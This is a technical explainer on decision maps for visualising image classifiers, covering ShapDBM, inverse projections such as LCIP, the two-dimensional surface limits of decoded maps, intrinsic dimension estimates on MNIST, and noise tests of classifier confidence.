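Wang recommends DBM to anyone who already has a preferred projection, and advises against DeepView if speed or smoothness matters. If more than one option remains, the developer should compare their scores on their own data. These results make DBM a sensible first choice for MNIST, but the outcome was different on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image format, so a ranking on one dataset is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

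### ShapDBM and fragmented maps

ShapDBM, a method by Watkin and colleagues, projects images using each pixel's contribution to the classifier's output instead of the pixel's value. It measures these contributions with *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding the pixel to those already included, over all the orders in which the pixels could be added.

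For example, suppose an image has two pixels, A and B. The classifier's score is 0 with neither, 2 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 5 with both. A adds 2 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. B adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2. The two values add up to the full score of 5. With 784 pixels, there are far too many groups to try, so Watkin and colleagues used an approximation designed for neural networks.

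ShapDBM then works in three steps:

1. Compute the Shapley values of every image, and use t-SNE to place images with similar values near each other.
2. Train NNInv to turn each position back into the original image, not into its Shapley values.
3. Decode and classify every pixel of the map as usual.

The change helps when images with the same label look very different, like the light and dark 3s among the house numbers, because the classifier may rely on the same strokes in both. Watkin and colleagues compared ShapDBM with an ordinary map made by running t-SNE on the pixels. They used MNIST, the street-view house numbers (SVHN), and CIFAR-4, a set of colour photographs of aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships.

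| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Map accuracy, ordinary map | Map accuracy, ShapDBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

(For the ordinary MNIST map, the paper's text gives 95.8 per cent instead of the 96.8 in its table.)

The ordinary SVHN map was split into small islands. Both maps showed the same classifier, so much of this fragmentation must have come from the projection and its inverse. The classifier read 95.3 per cent of the house numbers correctly, but only about a quarter of the images landed on the colour of the classifier's own label. A developer who saw only the ordinary map might conclude that the classifier had fragmented the input space and needed repair, so it is worth checking a fragmented map's accuracy before trying to fix the classifier.

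A tidier map is not necessarily more accurate. On CIFAR-4, Watkin and colleagues preferred ShapDBM to the ordinary map because its zones were more compact, but its map accuracy was five points lower. Its zone for ships was far too large. Map recall for ships was 0.94, but map precision was only 0.33, so about two thirds of the images in that zone had other labels. On MNIST, map recall for 3s was 0.76 and map precision for 8s was 0.66.

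The rebuilt images were also poor. On SVHN, ShapDBM preserved the shapes of the digits better than the ordinary map but lost much of their colour. On CIFAR-4, neither method's rebuilt images resembled the originals. Watkin and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because a decision map is meant to show the classifier's behaviour, not to reproduce the data. That argument is reasonable for SVHN, where most rebuilt images kept their label, but less convincing for CIFAR-4, where more than half changed label.

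Watkin and colleagues used a single random seed, so the differences of about five points on MNIST and CIFAR-4 could be partly due to chance. The 60-point gain on SVHN is probably too large for chance to explain. ShapDBM is also slow. Computing the Shapley values for the full SVHN set took about 21 hours. A subset of 10,000 images took about three hours and gave a map accuracy of 86.2 per cent, slightly higher than the full set's.

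## How much of the input space the map covers

A decision map can score well on every check against real images and still leave out nearly all of the input space, because the decoded surface has no volume in 784 dimensions. A finer grid or longer training does not change this, because it follows from how a neural network computes its output.

### Why the decoded images form a surface

A function is *Lipschitz* if some fixed number *L* limits how much it can stretch any distance:

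‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for every pair of points z and z′.

Every ordinary neural network decoder with finite weights meets this condition. The weighted sums in a layer stretch distances by at most a fixed factor that depends on the weights. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, and the sigmoid shrinks it to a quarter or less. The limits for each step multiply, so *L* is finite for the whole network, though it may be large.

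Now take a plotting range 8 units wide and cut it into N × N small squares. No point in a small square is more than 5.66/N from its centre. Every image decoded from that square therefore lies within 5.66L/N of the image decoded from the centre. This gives N² balls in the input space that together contain every decoded image. The volume of a ball in 784 dimensions is proportional to the 784th power of its radius, so the total volume is at most

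N² · C · (5.66L/N)⁷⁸⁴ = C′ / N⁷⁸²,

where C and C′ do not depend on N. Doubling N divides this limit by 2⁷⁸², or about 10²³⁵. Since N can be as large as one likes, the volume of the decoded surface must be zero.

The same count gives the surface's dimension. Halving the radius of the balls quadruples the number needed to cover the surface, as expected for a two-dimensional sheet. The number needed to fill the input space would grow by a factor of 2⁷⁸⁴. The surface can also have fewer than two dimensions. For example, it shrinks to a curve if the decoder ignores one of the two coordinates. *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (2017) notes that a generator's output can have fewer dimensions than its latent space, but not more.

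Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove a similar result for networks that generate images from random codes. The result covers networks built from weighted sums and either ReLU or smooth increasing functions such as the sigmoid. A decoder of this kind with a 16-number code therefore produces a set of at most 16 dimensions, which still has zero volume in the 784-dimensional input space.

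A tiny random shift is enough to stop two low-dimensional sets from lining up. After such a shift, a surface and a set of digits with a few dozen dimensions will almost certainly not touch in 784-dimensional space.

### The objection from space-filling curves

In 1890, Giuseppe Peano found a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, so a continuous function can turn a one-dimensional line into a two-dimensional area. Wang and Telea raise this as an objection to the idea that a map must show a surface, since perhaps a decoder could fold the plane so intricately that it filled the input space.

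David Hilbert's 1891 version of the curve shows how much stretching that would take. Step *n* cuts a line of length 1 into 4ⁿ pieces and assigns each piece to one of 4ⁿ squares with sides of 1/2ⁿ. The two ends of a piece are 1/4ⁿ apart on the line but 1/2ⁿ apart in the square, so the curve stretches the distance by a factor of 2ⁿ. The factor is 2 at the first step and 1,024 at the tenth. Because it grows without limit, no finite *L* can bound it, so a network with finite weights cannot compute such a curve.

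Wang and Telea answer the objection similarly in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (2025). They argue that existing inverse projections consist of differentiable functions, which cannot produce such fractal shapes.

Even a space-filling decoder would not help much, because a plot has a limited number of pixels. Dividing each of the 784 axes into a light half and a dark half splits the input space into about 10²³⁶ cells. Each pixel of the map represents one image, so a map of 500 by 500 pixels could include images from at most 250,000 of these cells.

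### The images that share a code

The encoder gives many images the same position on the plot. An image *x* has the code *z* if it satisfies two equations, e₁(x) = z₁ and e₂(x) = z₂. Each equation usually removes one dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives the example of a sphere, where the equation x₁² + x₂² + x₃² = 1 picks out a two-dimensional surface from three-dimensional space. Two equations in 784 pixel values therefore usually leave a 782-dimensional set of images with the same code. The set can even have all 784 dimensions, since an encoder with ReLU layers may give the same code to every image in a region of the input space.

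With PCA, two images share a code if they differ only by a pattern of light and dark that is perpendicular to both principal directions. The classifier takes all 784 pixels as input, so adding such a pattern may change the label it assigns, but the map shows only the label of *g*(*z*).

An example with three "pixels" makes this concrete. Let the encoder keep the first two numbers, so that e(x) = (x₁, x₂), and let the decoder set the third to zero, so that g(z) = (z₁, z₂, 0). The classifier returns the label A when

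x₁ + 5x₃ > 0

and B otherwise. Every image of the form (−1, 0, x₃) has the code (−1, 0). The classifier labels those with x₃ above 0.2 as A and the rest as B. The map shows B, because the decoder returns (−1, 0, 0).

### The boundary on the map is a cross-section

Wang and Telea studied how the decoded surface meets the true decision zones, using data with few enough dimensions to draw. They took the Iris dataset of flower measurements and kept three of its four measurements and two of its three species, leaving 100 flowers. They trained six classifiers on these and had each one label a grid of 150 by 150 by 150 points, which gave them the true zones and the boundary between them in three dimensions. They then added the surfaces decoded from the DBM, SDBM and DeepView maps.

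Each surface passed among the points representing the flowers and cut the true boundary roughly at right angles. The line between two colours on a decision map was the curve where the surface met the boundary. The same should happen with MNIST. Its boundary has 783 dimensions and the surface has two, so in 784-dimensional space they normally meet in a set of 783 + 2 − 784 = 1 dimension, which is a curve.

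The position of the surface therefore affects which part of the boundary the map shows. The surfaces from DBM and SDBM were smooth and ran at some distance from many of the flowers, while DeepView's was rougher and connected the flowers more closely. Wang and Telea conclude that DBM and SDBM show more of how a classifier extrapolates beyond its training data, while DeepView mainly shows how the classifier behaves near and between the training examples.

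### Distances to the boundary

The three-pixel example also shows how a point deep inside a zone on the map can be close to the true boundary. The surface consists of images with x₃ = 0, so the map changes colour where z₁ = 0. The point (−1, 0) looks 1 unit away from the boundary. But the true boundary is the plane x₁ + 5x₃ = 0, and the distance to it from (−1, 0, 0) is

|−1 + 5 · 0| / √(1² + 5²) = 1/√26 ≈ 0.196.

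The nearest boundary point is about (−0.962, 0, 0.192), which lies off the surface. The error arises because the classifier is most sensitive to x₃, the one direction that the map leaves out. Stretching does not contribute, because this decoder preserves all distances on the plane.

For any linear classifier and any flat, undistorted surface, the map overstates the distance by a factor of

‖w‖ / ‖wₛ‖,

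where *w* is the list of the classifier's weights and *wₛ* is the part of *w* that runs along the surface. Suppose the classifier gives equal weight to all *n* directions and the surface runs along two of them. The factor is then √(n/2), which is only 1.22 in three dimensions but √392 ≈ 19.8 in 784. A digit that looks 2 units from the boundary would actually be about 0.1 away. If no part of *w* runs along the surface, the map has a single colour and no boundary, however close the true one is.

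The factor for a real digit classifier could be quite different. Its boundaries are usually curved, and training places the decoded surface near real digits, so the surface may follow some of the directions that matter most to the classifier. The right angles in the Iris test are encouraging, since the factor is 1 where the surface meets a flat boundary at a right angle. But a flat surface misses only one direction in three-dimensional space, compared with 782 in MNIST's input space. The adversarial search by Rodrigues and colleagues found boundaries very close to clothing images almost everywhere, which suggests that the problem also affects nonlinear classifiers.

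On an undistorted surface, the true boundary can be closer than it appears on the map but not farther away, because every boundary point on the map is also on the true boundary.

### One zone that looks like two

A zone can also appear to be in pieces when it is not. Keep the decoder g(z) = (z₁, z₂, 0), but let the zone for A have the shape of a thick letter U:

- The left arm covers x₁ from −2 to −1, and the right arm covers x₁ from 1 to 2. Both cover x₃ from −1 to 3.
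- The base joins the arms. It covers x₁ from −2 to 2 and x₃ from −2 to −1.
- All three parts cover x₂ from −1 to 1.

The surface at x₃ = 0 cuts through both arms above the base, so the map shows two islands of A, each 1 unit wide, with a gap of 2 units between them. Yet a path from (−1.5, 0, 0) down to (−1.5, 0, −1.5), across to (1.5, 0, −1.5) and up to (1.5, 0, 0) stays inside A. If the surface were at x₃ = −1.5, the map would show a single rectangle, and at x₃ = −3 it would show no A. LCIP, the adjustable inverse projection by Wang and colleagues, lets the user move the surface in this way.

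A single connected patch on the map is stronger evidence. If the decoder is continuous, any path across the patch decodes to a path of gradually changing images in the input space, all with the same label. Those images therefore belong to one connected piece of the zone, as long as the patch has no breaks too small for the map's pixels to show.

In the Iris test, a decision tree also produced a zone that really was in two pieces. Of the three maps, only the one from DBM showed both pieces. When Wang and Telea repeated the test with six inverse projections and a different projection for DBM, none of the maps showed them. But some of the maps of logistic regression had disconnected zones, although its true boundary was a flat plane. The number of islands on a map is therefore an unreliable guide to the number of pieces in a zone.

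### Measuring the lost dimensions on MNIST

For data that cannot be drawn, Wang and Telea estimated the intrinsic dimension before and after a round trip. They used 5,000 MNIST images and this procedure:

1. Find the 120 nearest neighbours of an image.
2. Run PCA on those neighbours to find the directions in which they vary most.
3. Count how many directions, starting with the largest, are needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance.
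4. Repeat for every image and average the counts.

They then projected and decoded all the images and measured the results in the same way. They repeated this with motion-sensor data and with artificial clusters that spread equally in 100 dimensions.

| Data | Artificial clusters | Motion sensors | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.13 | 54.01 | 53.33 |
| After DBM | 2.00 | 2.94 | 3.85 |
| After SDBM | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
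| After DeepView | 3.67 | 6.85 | 6.02 |

A surface can score above 2 because PCA measures variation along straight lines. A bent wire is one-dimensional but needs two or three straight directions to describe it, and a sharply folded sheet needs more than two. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example in which a linear method assigned 98 dimensions to a single curve winding through a 100-dimensional space. A score can also fall slightly below 2 because in some neighbourhoods one direction accounts for 95 per cent of the variance.

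Wang and Telea also measured the dimension at each pixel of a 500 by 500 map. For DBM and SDBM, it was exactly 2 almost everywhere. DeepView averaged 2.20 and reached 9 near some of the motion-sensor data. When they magnified areas with high values, the estimate fell to very nearly 2. The high estimates came from folds too fine for the original pixels to resolve.

The figure of 53.33 for the original digits is much less certain. In their later study, Wang and Telea counted only directions that each explained at least 1 per cent of the variance, and the estimate for MNIST fell to 20.04. They changed the rule because one inverse projection, iLAMP, sometimes had 85 per cent of its variance in two directions but needed over 500 tiny ones to reach 95 per cent.

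Other methods disagree even more, including on a single digit:

| Method | Images | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, directions covering 95% of the variance | All digits | 53.33 |
| PCA, directions with at least 1% each | All digits | 20.04 |
| Five methods based on distances between images | Digit 1 | 7.92 to 12.98 |
| Local PCA | Digit 1 | 15.41 |
| Curvature-adjusted PCA | Digit 1 | 84.66 |
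| Diffusion model | Digit 1 | 66 |
| Diffusion model | Digit 9 | 152 |

The estimates from 7.92 to 84.66 are from Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, who used 6,742 images of the digit 1. They suspect that the two PCA methods give estimates that are too high because many tiny variations add up in a space with so many dimensions. Estimates also depend on the neighbourhood size. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares six estimators on the same digit, and their results moved from 8 to 13 as that size changed.

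*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the diffusion estimates and reports that an older distance-based method severely underestimates the dimension. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. For a slightly noisy image, its correction points almost straight back towards the set of clean images. Stanczuk and colleagues collect many such corrections around one image, count the directions they cover, and subtract that number from the dimension of the whole space. The method gave 11 and 51 for spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions, but nobody knows the true dimension for MNIST.

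Pottier and colleagues cite an autoencoder that rebuilt MNIST accurately from only five numbers, which is at the low end of estimates of how many dimensions the digits vary in. Even if five is right, a two-dimensional map would leave out three of those dimensions. Whatever the right figure is, the map leaves out 782 of the input space's 784 dimensions.

### Six inverse projections compared

Wang and Telea's later study added three inverse projections: iLAMP, radial basis functions, and iMDS, which Blumberg and colleagues published before MultiInv. All six methods produced essentially two-dimensional structures, but the shapes differed considerably.

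Radial basis functions and iLAMP are built to reproduce each image used to build them exactly at its position on the map, so their round-trip error on those images is zero. Near the dots, their estimated dimension was close to that of the data. Elsewhere it was about 2, although iLAMP also had high values in bands spreading out from the dots. When one such area of iLAMP's MNIST map was magnified, the estimate fell to almost 2 except right beside the dots. A surface can pass through any finite number of images without gaining a dimension, just as a string can pass through any number of beads, so zero error on the images used to build the map doesn't guarantee low error on new ones.

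With iMDS, the estimated dimension was high across the whole map because its randomly chosen reference images scattered the decoded points around what was essentially a plane. On MNIST, its rebuilt digits were little more than noise.

The surfaces that fitted the data most closely were the most crumpled. In the Iris test, DeepView and iLAMP gave complicated boundaries even for logistic regression, whose boundaries are flat. A crumpled surface can cross a flat boundary many times, and a small change in the classifier can move those crossings a long way on the map. Wang and Telea therefore prefer DBM, SDBM or UMAP with radial basis functions, even though DBM and SDBM rebuild the training images less accurately.

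When DBM and SDBM were given codes of up to 25 numbers, the rebuilt images became more accurate. Their estimated dimension also rose, but levelled off at around 10 to 20 for DBM and 5 for SDBM.

### What a cross-section can still show

Despite these limits, Wang and Telea found that decision maps convey global properties of the true boundaries quite well. In the Iris test, the maps correctly showed that logistic regression, the support vector machine and the neural network had smoother boundaries than the random forest, the decision tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier. A cross-section cannot show the whole boundary, but a boundary that is jagged throughout will usually look jagged wherever a smooth surface cuts it.

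The evidence for this comes from six classifiers and three measurements of 100 flowers, and Wang and Telea judged the smoothness by eye. Nobody can draw the true boundary for MNIST for comparison, but a developer can train a logistic regression on the same digits and map it with the same decoder. If the regression's boundaries, which are flat in the input space, look ragged on the map, as they did on the older DBM map of clothing, ragged boundaries on the neural network's map are weak evidence about the network.

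## Reading the empty areas of the plot

Most pixels of a typical decision map lie in gaps, yet they have the same solid colours as the pixels near real images.

### Two causes of one colour

The colour at a point *z* in a gap depends on the image *g*(*z*) that the decoder generates there and the label that the classifier gives that image. A developer who finds a surprising colour can change one of these at a time to find the cause. Suppose a pixel between the 4s and the 9s has the colour for 9. If a second decoder produces a clear 4 at the same point and the classifier labels it 4, the first decoder caused the surprising colour. If the first decoder's image looks like a 4 to everyone who sees it, the classifier has probably made a mistake.

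The label is easy to verify, because rerunning the classifier on the same image gives the same answer, but the image itself is much harder to verify. Wang and Telea point out that there is no formal way to tell when an inverse projection is wrong in a gap, or by how much, so training has no firm target there. The loss counts errors only at the dots, so two decoders can have the same loss and produce different digits in the same gap.

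The margins of the map, beyond the outermost dots, are even less reliable than the gaps between clusters, because the decoder has real images on only one side of a margin instead of both. Watkin and colleagues found small islands in the far corners of their map of house numbers and note that decision maps are known to be inaccurate there.

### Adding back what the projection lost

LCIP, short for loss-controlled inverse projection, gives the decoder more to work with than a position. Wang and colleagues start from a finished layout, such as one from t-SNE, and add a code of 16 numbers for whatever the layout leaves out. The method trains three networks:

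- An encoder turns each image *x* into the extra code *v*(*x*).
- A decoder turns the image's position and its extra code, 18 numbers in all, back into an image.
- A third network tries to guess the position from the extra code alone.

The third network learns to guess as well as it can. The encoder and decoder learn to minimise

J = L_rec − λ·L_pos,

where L_rec is the reconstruction error, L_pos is the third network's error and λ is 0.1 for MNIST. Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the third network guesses badly, so it learns to keep information about the position out of the extra code.

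To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a new network to predict t-SNE positions from the extra codes of MNIST digits. It explained only 1 per cent of the variation in the positions, compared with 89 per cent when they trained LCIP without the third network. They also decoded a grid of images between a 0 and a 7. In the full version, changing the position changed the digit, and changing the extra code changed the handwriting style. Without the third network, changing the position did not change the digit, which would make the decoder useless for a decision map.

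A gap has no image to encode, so LCIP estimates the extra code there from the codes of the training images. It either fits a smooth surface to those codes or takes a weighted average of the codes of the ten nearest dots. The image at *z* is then *g*(*z*, *v*(*z*)), where *v*(*z*) is the estimated code. Halfway between an upright digit and a slanted one, averaging the style codes may give a single digit with half the slant, whereas averaging the pixels gives two overlapping digits.

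The estimate is also the method's weak point. Using it on 5,000 test digits, LCIP had about the same error as iLAMP, radial basis functions and NNinv. When Wang and colleagues gave the decoder each test digit's own extra code instead, its error was lower than the other methods'. A gap in the plot has no digit to take that code from, so the decoder has to rely on the estimate there.

### One point, two digits

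Wang and colleagues picked 13 points on a projection of MNIST, at various distances from the plotted data. They decoded each point with all four methods and compared the results by eye. LCIP produced the most plausible digits, even at points far from any data. At five of the points, iLAMP produced grey backgrounds, which no MNIST image has.

Point K lies between the cluster of 4s and the cluster of 6s, close to a single stray 2; the other 2s are at the bottom of the plot. At K, iLAMP and radial basis functions generated an image of a 2, while NNinv and LCIP generated a 6. A classifier that reads both images correctly would therefore colour this pixel as a 2 on two of the maps and as a 6 on the other two, even though all four maps have the same dots and classifier. This is an inference from the images, since Wang and colleagues did not run a classifier at these points. The methods had similar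 errors on test digits, so those errors did not reveal the disagreement.

It is not obvious which pair of methods was right. Wang and colleagues attribute the 2 to oversensitivity to an outlier, and recommend LCIP for avoiding this. But the stray dot is a real image, and 2 is the only digit supported by a real image very close to K. The 6 better fits one of the large clusters on either side. A developer who wants to know what lies between the 4s and 6s would prefer the 6, while one investigating odd images would prefer the 2.

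The researchers also decoded a line of points from a 9 to an 8. The other three methods produced shapes along the way that didn't look like any digit, probably because of a few stray dots near the line. LCIP changed the 9 into the 8 gradually. The researchers consider this sequence more natural, but there is no correct sequence to compare it with.

### Moving the surface

The 16 extra numbers mean that each point of the plane has many possible images, of which an ordinary map shows one. LCIP lets the user choose others. The user picks a *source*, which is any point zₛ on the plane, and a *target*, which is a real image xₜ. The extra code at every point *z* then changes to

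v(z) + α · exp(−‖z − zₛ‖² / 2σ²) · (v(xₜ) − v(zₛ)).

α sets how strongly the target influences the surface, and σ sets how far that influence extends. With α = 1, the source gets exactly the target's extra code. Points at distance σ from the source get 61 per cent of the change, and points at 3σ get about 1 per cent, so the decoded surface bulges near the source and barely changes farther away. A negative α pushes the surface away from the target. On MNIST, choosing a slanted 0 as the target made the other digits slant too, without turning them into 0s.

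Wang and colleagues measured how much more of the input space the controls reach by estimating the intrinsic dimension near each decoded image, counting only directions with at least 5 per cent of the local variance. For a grid of 100 by 100 points decoded without the controls, the average was about 2. They then decoded the grid at 50 values of α between 0 and 0.2, with one target, and measured all 500,000 images together. The average rose to about 3. Each value of α still gives a surface, and the third dimension comes from combining the 50 surfaces. Wang and colleagues expect further targets to add more dimensions, but the decoder has 18 inputs, so no choice of targets could produce more than 18 of the 784 dimensions.

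Wang and colleagues' example of a decision map uses three-dimensional artificial data with six classes, and the classifier is a small neural network. At α = 0, the map shows one fixed surface, as other methods do. At α = 0.9, the surface near the source stretches towards the target, and at α = −0.8 it bends the other way. The coloured zones change each time, although the classifier stays the same. Wang and colleagues did not publish a similar map for MNIST.

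They measured how much the image at each point depends on the extra code. They decoded every point with the codes of 5,000 training images and divided the variance of the resulting images by the variance of the training images. On animal faces and motion-sensor data, the images varied more in the gaps than near the dots. On MNIST, the amount of variation seemed unrelated to the distance from the dots. Even near the dots, a digit map may therefore show one arbitrary image out of a wide range. A developer could also classify the 5,000 images decoded at a single point. If the classifier labels 4,900 of them as 6, the label at that point depends little on handwriting style.

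### The 8s between the clusters

Watkin and colleagues made an MNIST map with ShapDBM, which arranges images by their Shapley values. The areas between clusters on this map are mostly labeled 8, as are the patches where 1s meet 4s and where some 3s lie among the 1s. This explains the map's low precision for 8s. The ordinary map, arranged by pixel values, also has 8s between its clusters, but fewer. Both maps show the same classifier, so the extra 8s must come from the images the decoder generates.

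Watkin and colleagues do not explain why the label is 8. The decoder may be blending neighbouring digits into shapes that look like 8s. A calculator's 8 lights all seven segments and every other digit lights some of them, so overlaying two digits tends to produce something closer to an 8. Handwritten digits are less regular, but a blurred mixture of a 3 and a 6 could easily have two loops. The few rebuilt digits they show are consistent with this explanation. In both maps these are less sharp than the originals, and the tail of a 4 is blurriest in ShapDBM's version.

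Another possibility is that the classifier labels many unfamiliar images 8, whatever their shape. To help decide between the two, a developer could average the pixels of random pairs of test digits, excluding 8s, and count how many of the averages the classifier labels 8. A share near one in ten would count against the conjecture. Looking at the decoded images in the gaps would also help, since an image labeled 8 that has no loops would need a different explanation.

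### Plausible digits or unfamiliar images

LCIP aims to fill gaps with images that could belong to the dataset. Watkin and colleagues take a different view. They argue that ShapDBM's poor reconstructions show that its map samples the input space farther from the data, which they consider better for exploring a classifier. Staying close to the data is, in their view, less informative. (Alexandru Telea is an author of both papers.)

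The best reason to prefer plausible images is that people can judge them. If the decoded image is clearly a 6 and the classifier labels it 4, the developer has found an error that could also occur with a real digit. A grey smear has no correct label, so the developer learns little from it about how well the classifier will read handwriting. Plausible images can also be used as extra training data.

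But plausible images can make a gap look better understood than it is. Wang and colleagues asked 15 people to tell ten real pictures of animals from ten that LCIP had generated. The participants were right only 40 per cent of the time, less often than if they had guessed. That is a good result for realism, though partly due to StyleGAN2, the existing image generator that turned LCIP's output into pictures. However, the researchers chose the pictures' positions according to the density of the dots, so the experiment provides little evidence about gaps. LCIP is also limited to combinations of features that lie between those in the data, and it could not reliably transfer a protruding tongue from a dog to a cat.

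The best argument for including unfamiliar images is that developers already know how the classifier performs near its data from measuring its accuracy on test images. A map limited to that region mostly repeats this information. The classifier will also label any other input it receives, and a decoder that produces images unlike the data may reveal a large zone that nobody expected.

Watkin and colleagues use the poor reconstructions to infer the greater distance, and do not report measuring it. This inference is unreliable because a blurred average of several digits is usually closer to each of those digits than the digits are to one another. They also cite Wang and Telea in support, but Wang and Telea suggest choosing a method according to where in the input space one wants to study the classifier, and do not rank the two kinds of map.

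Plausible images are better for learning how a digit classifier will treat handwriting, because their labels can be right or wrong. Unfamiliar images are useful for finding unexpected behaviour, as long as the developer doesn't assume that the few a decoder produces are typical of the rest.

### A procedure for one gap

A developer can investigate a single point *z* in a gap as follows:

1. Check whether the gap on the plot is also a gap in the data.
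2. Decode *z* and look at the image.
3. Find the real images nearest to it in the input space.
4. Repeat with several decoders and random seeds.
5. Report the label only if it persists, and say how often it did.

Step 1 matters because a projection can create gaps. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat plane. The t-SNE plot of these points had clusters and gaps that were not in the data, and common quality measures hardly registered the change. Their own measure, the Gap Index, divides the plot into triangles with a dot at each corner and none inside. For each triangle it computes

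D = (A − B) / max(A, B),

where A is the triangle's share of the total area on the plot and B is the share of the triangle with the same three corners in the input space. If a triangle takes up 2 per cent of the plot but only 0.5 per cent of the total in the input space, D is (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The projection has stretched this gap to four times its proper share. A value near 0 means that the gap has about the right size.

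Ros and colleagues warn that ordinary distances in a high-dimensional space, such as this one with 784 dimensions, can give all the triangles similar areas. D then reflects little more than how densely the dots lie on the plot. They suggest trying other distances, such as the sum of the absolute pixel differences. Distances between an autoencoder's 16-number codes are another option.

In step 2, the developer should write down which digit the image resembles before looking at the classifier's label, because knowing the label makes it easier to see that digit in the image. Decoding a few points around *z* is also useful. If the image changes completely within two or three pixels of *z*, the label there applies only to a very small area.

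The distance measured in step 3 shows how unfamiliar the decoded image is. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, Wang, Machado and Telea expected the distance to the nearest real image to grow away from the dots. The test digits can provide a scale for this distance. If 95 per cent of them lie within 8 units of their nearest training image, a decoded image 11 units from its nearest training image is unusual. A small distance is less conclusive, because an average of several images can also lie close to a real one, so the developer should look at the ten nearest training images as well. If they include 3s, 5s and 8s, the decoded image is probably a blend.

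Step 4 is difficult because an autoencoder's layout changes with the seed, so the same coordinates correspond to different images after retraining. One solution is to keep the layout fixed and retrain only the networks that reproduce or invert it. Dennig and Keim trained ten networks this way for each method they tested. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the plain autoencoder's test loss across the ten runs was less than 1 per cent of the average, but this does not show whether the networks agreed in the empty areas.

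With free layouts, the three real images at the corners of the triangle around *z* can serve as landmarks. The developer writes *z* as a weighted average of their positions,

z = w₁e(x₁) + w₂e(x₂) + w₃e(x₃), with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1,

and uses the same weights with the positions from the new encoder. If the new triangle is full of dots, the gap itself has not persisted, and its label on the first map deserves little attention.

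The developer should include at least two or three decoder designs, such as an autoencoder, NNinv and radial basis functions. Changing the seed is not enough, because decoders of one design tend to fill empty areas in the same way. For example, radial basis functions would produce a 2 at point K every time they used the same control points.

The number of runs also matters. If a design would give the label 6 in only half of all possible runs, five runs would still all give 6 about 3 per cent of the time, and ten runs would do so 0.1 per cent of the time. A report might say that a gap's label was 6 in 28 of 30 runs across three designs. If the label was 6 in 16 runs and 4 in the other 14, the report should say that it depends on the decoder.

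A label that appears in all 30 runs may still have a cause that the decoders share. They learn from the same digits, and most of them minimise squared error, so they may all draw the same blend. If blends do resemble 8s, that alone would make an 8 between two clusters appear in every run. The runs also test only the images that these decoders drew, not the others that share their position on the plot. A label that appears in every run can also be wrong. The developer can ask several people to read the decoded image. If they cannot agree on a digit, there is no correct label to compare with the classifier's.

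## Testing the classifier on images the decoder never produces

A decoder with a two-number code can produce only images on a two-dimensional surface in the input space, so testing the classifier elsewhere requires images from another source. A developer can sample images at random, follow straight lines away from known images, blend real images, or search for small changes to an image that alter its label. Most of these tests require only the classifier and a short program.

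### The noise test

The program generates 10,000 images by giving every pixel an independent random value between 0 and 1. It converts them to the classifier's input format, classifies them and counts the labels. If a share *p* of all such images has a certain label, the standard error of the measured share is

√(p(1 − p) / 10,000),

which is at most 0.5 percentage points, at *p* = 0.5. For a label with a share of 10 per cent, it is 0.3 points. A label that never appears among the 10,000 images probably has a share below 0.03 per cent.

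This kind of noise covers the 784-dimensional cube evenly, so the shares estimate how much of the cube's volume each decision zone fills. But nearly all of that volume consists of very similar static, with an average pixel value almost always between 0.47 and 0.53. MNIST digits average 0.13. Static with an average that low almost never appears in the sample, and the classifier may label it differently. The result therefore describes the chosen noise, not the input space in general. Shuffling the pixels of real digits gives static with the right brightness, and blurring that static gives smooth blotches. A developer should test several kinds of noise and report the label counts for each.

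In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured how an MNIST classifier's confidence varies with the type of unfamiliar image. They made half of their noise images from random pixels and half by shuffling the pixels of digits, then blurred them all and restored their contrast. They also tried a training method called ACET, which adds noise images to the training set. It alters each one to make the network as confident as possible, then teaches the network to give all ten digits equal confidence on it. The table gives the average confidence.

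| Images | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST test digits | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 82.1% | 75.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 65.4% | 23.9% |
| Grey photographs | 49.2% | 10.1% |
| Blurred noise | 46.3% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 16.2% |

The 46 per cent for blurred noise is about half the 91 per cent that Hendrycks and Gimpel found with Gaussian noise. The networks differed as well as the noise, so either or both could explain the gap, but a single figure for confidence on noise is clearly not enough. ACET cut confidence on noise to the minimum and raised the test error only from 0.51 to 0.66 per cent. It reduced confidence on letters much less, so a classifier can pass a noise test and still be confident about images that resemble its training data but have no correct digit.

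A noise test may return the same label nearly every time. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, prove that this must happen if the network changes slowly enough. Suppose its confidence in one label changes by at most L/28 per unit of distance in the input space. For an image of random pixels, that confidence is then within *t* of its median with a probability of at least

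1 − L·exp(−784πt² / L²) / (28πt).

(The lemma has 2π in the exponent, but its proof ends with π, which gives the more cautious bound.) With L = 1, only about two random images in a trillion could differ from the median by more than 0.1. But if a change of length 1 can lower the confidence from 100 to 50 per cent, L is at least 14. The formula then gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

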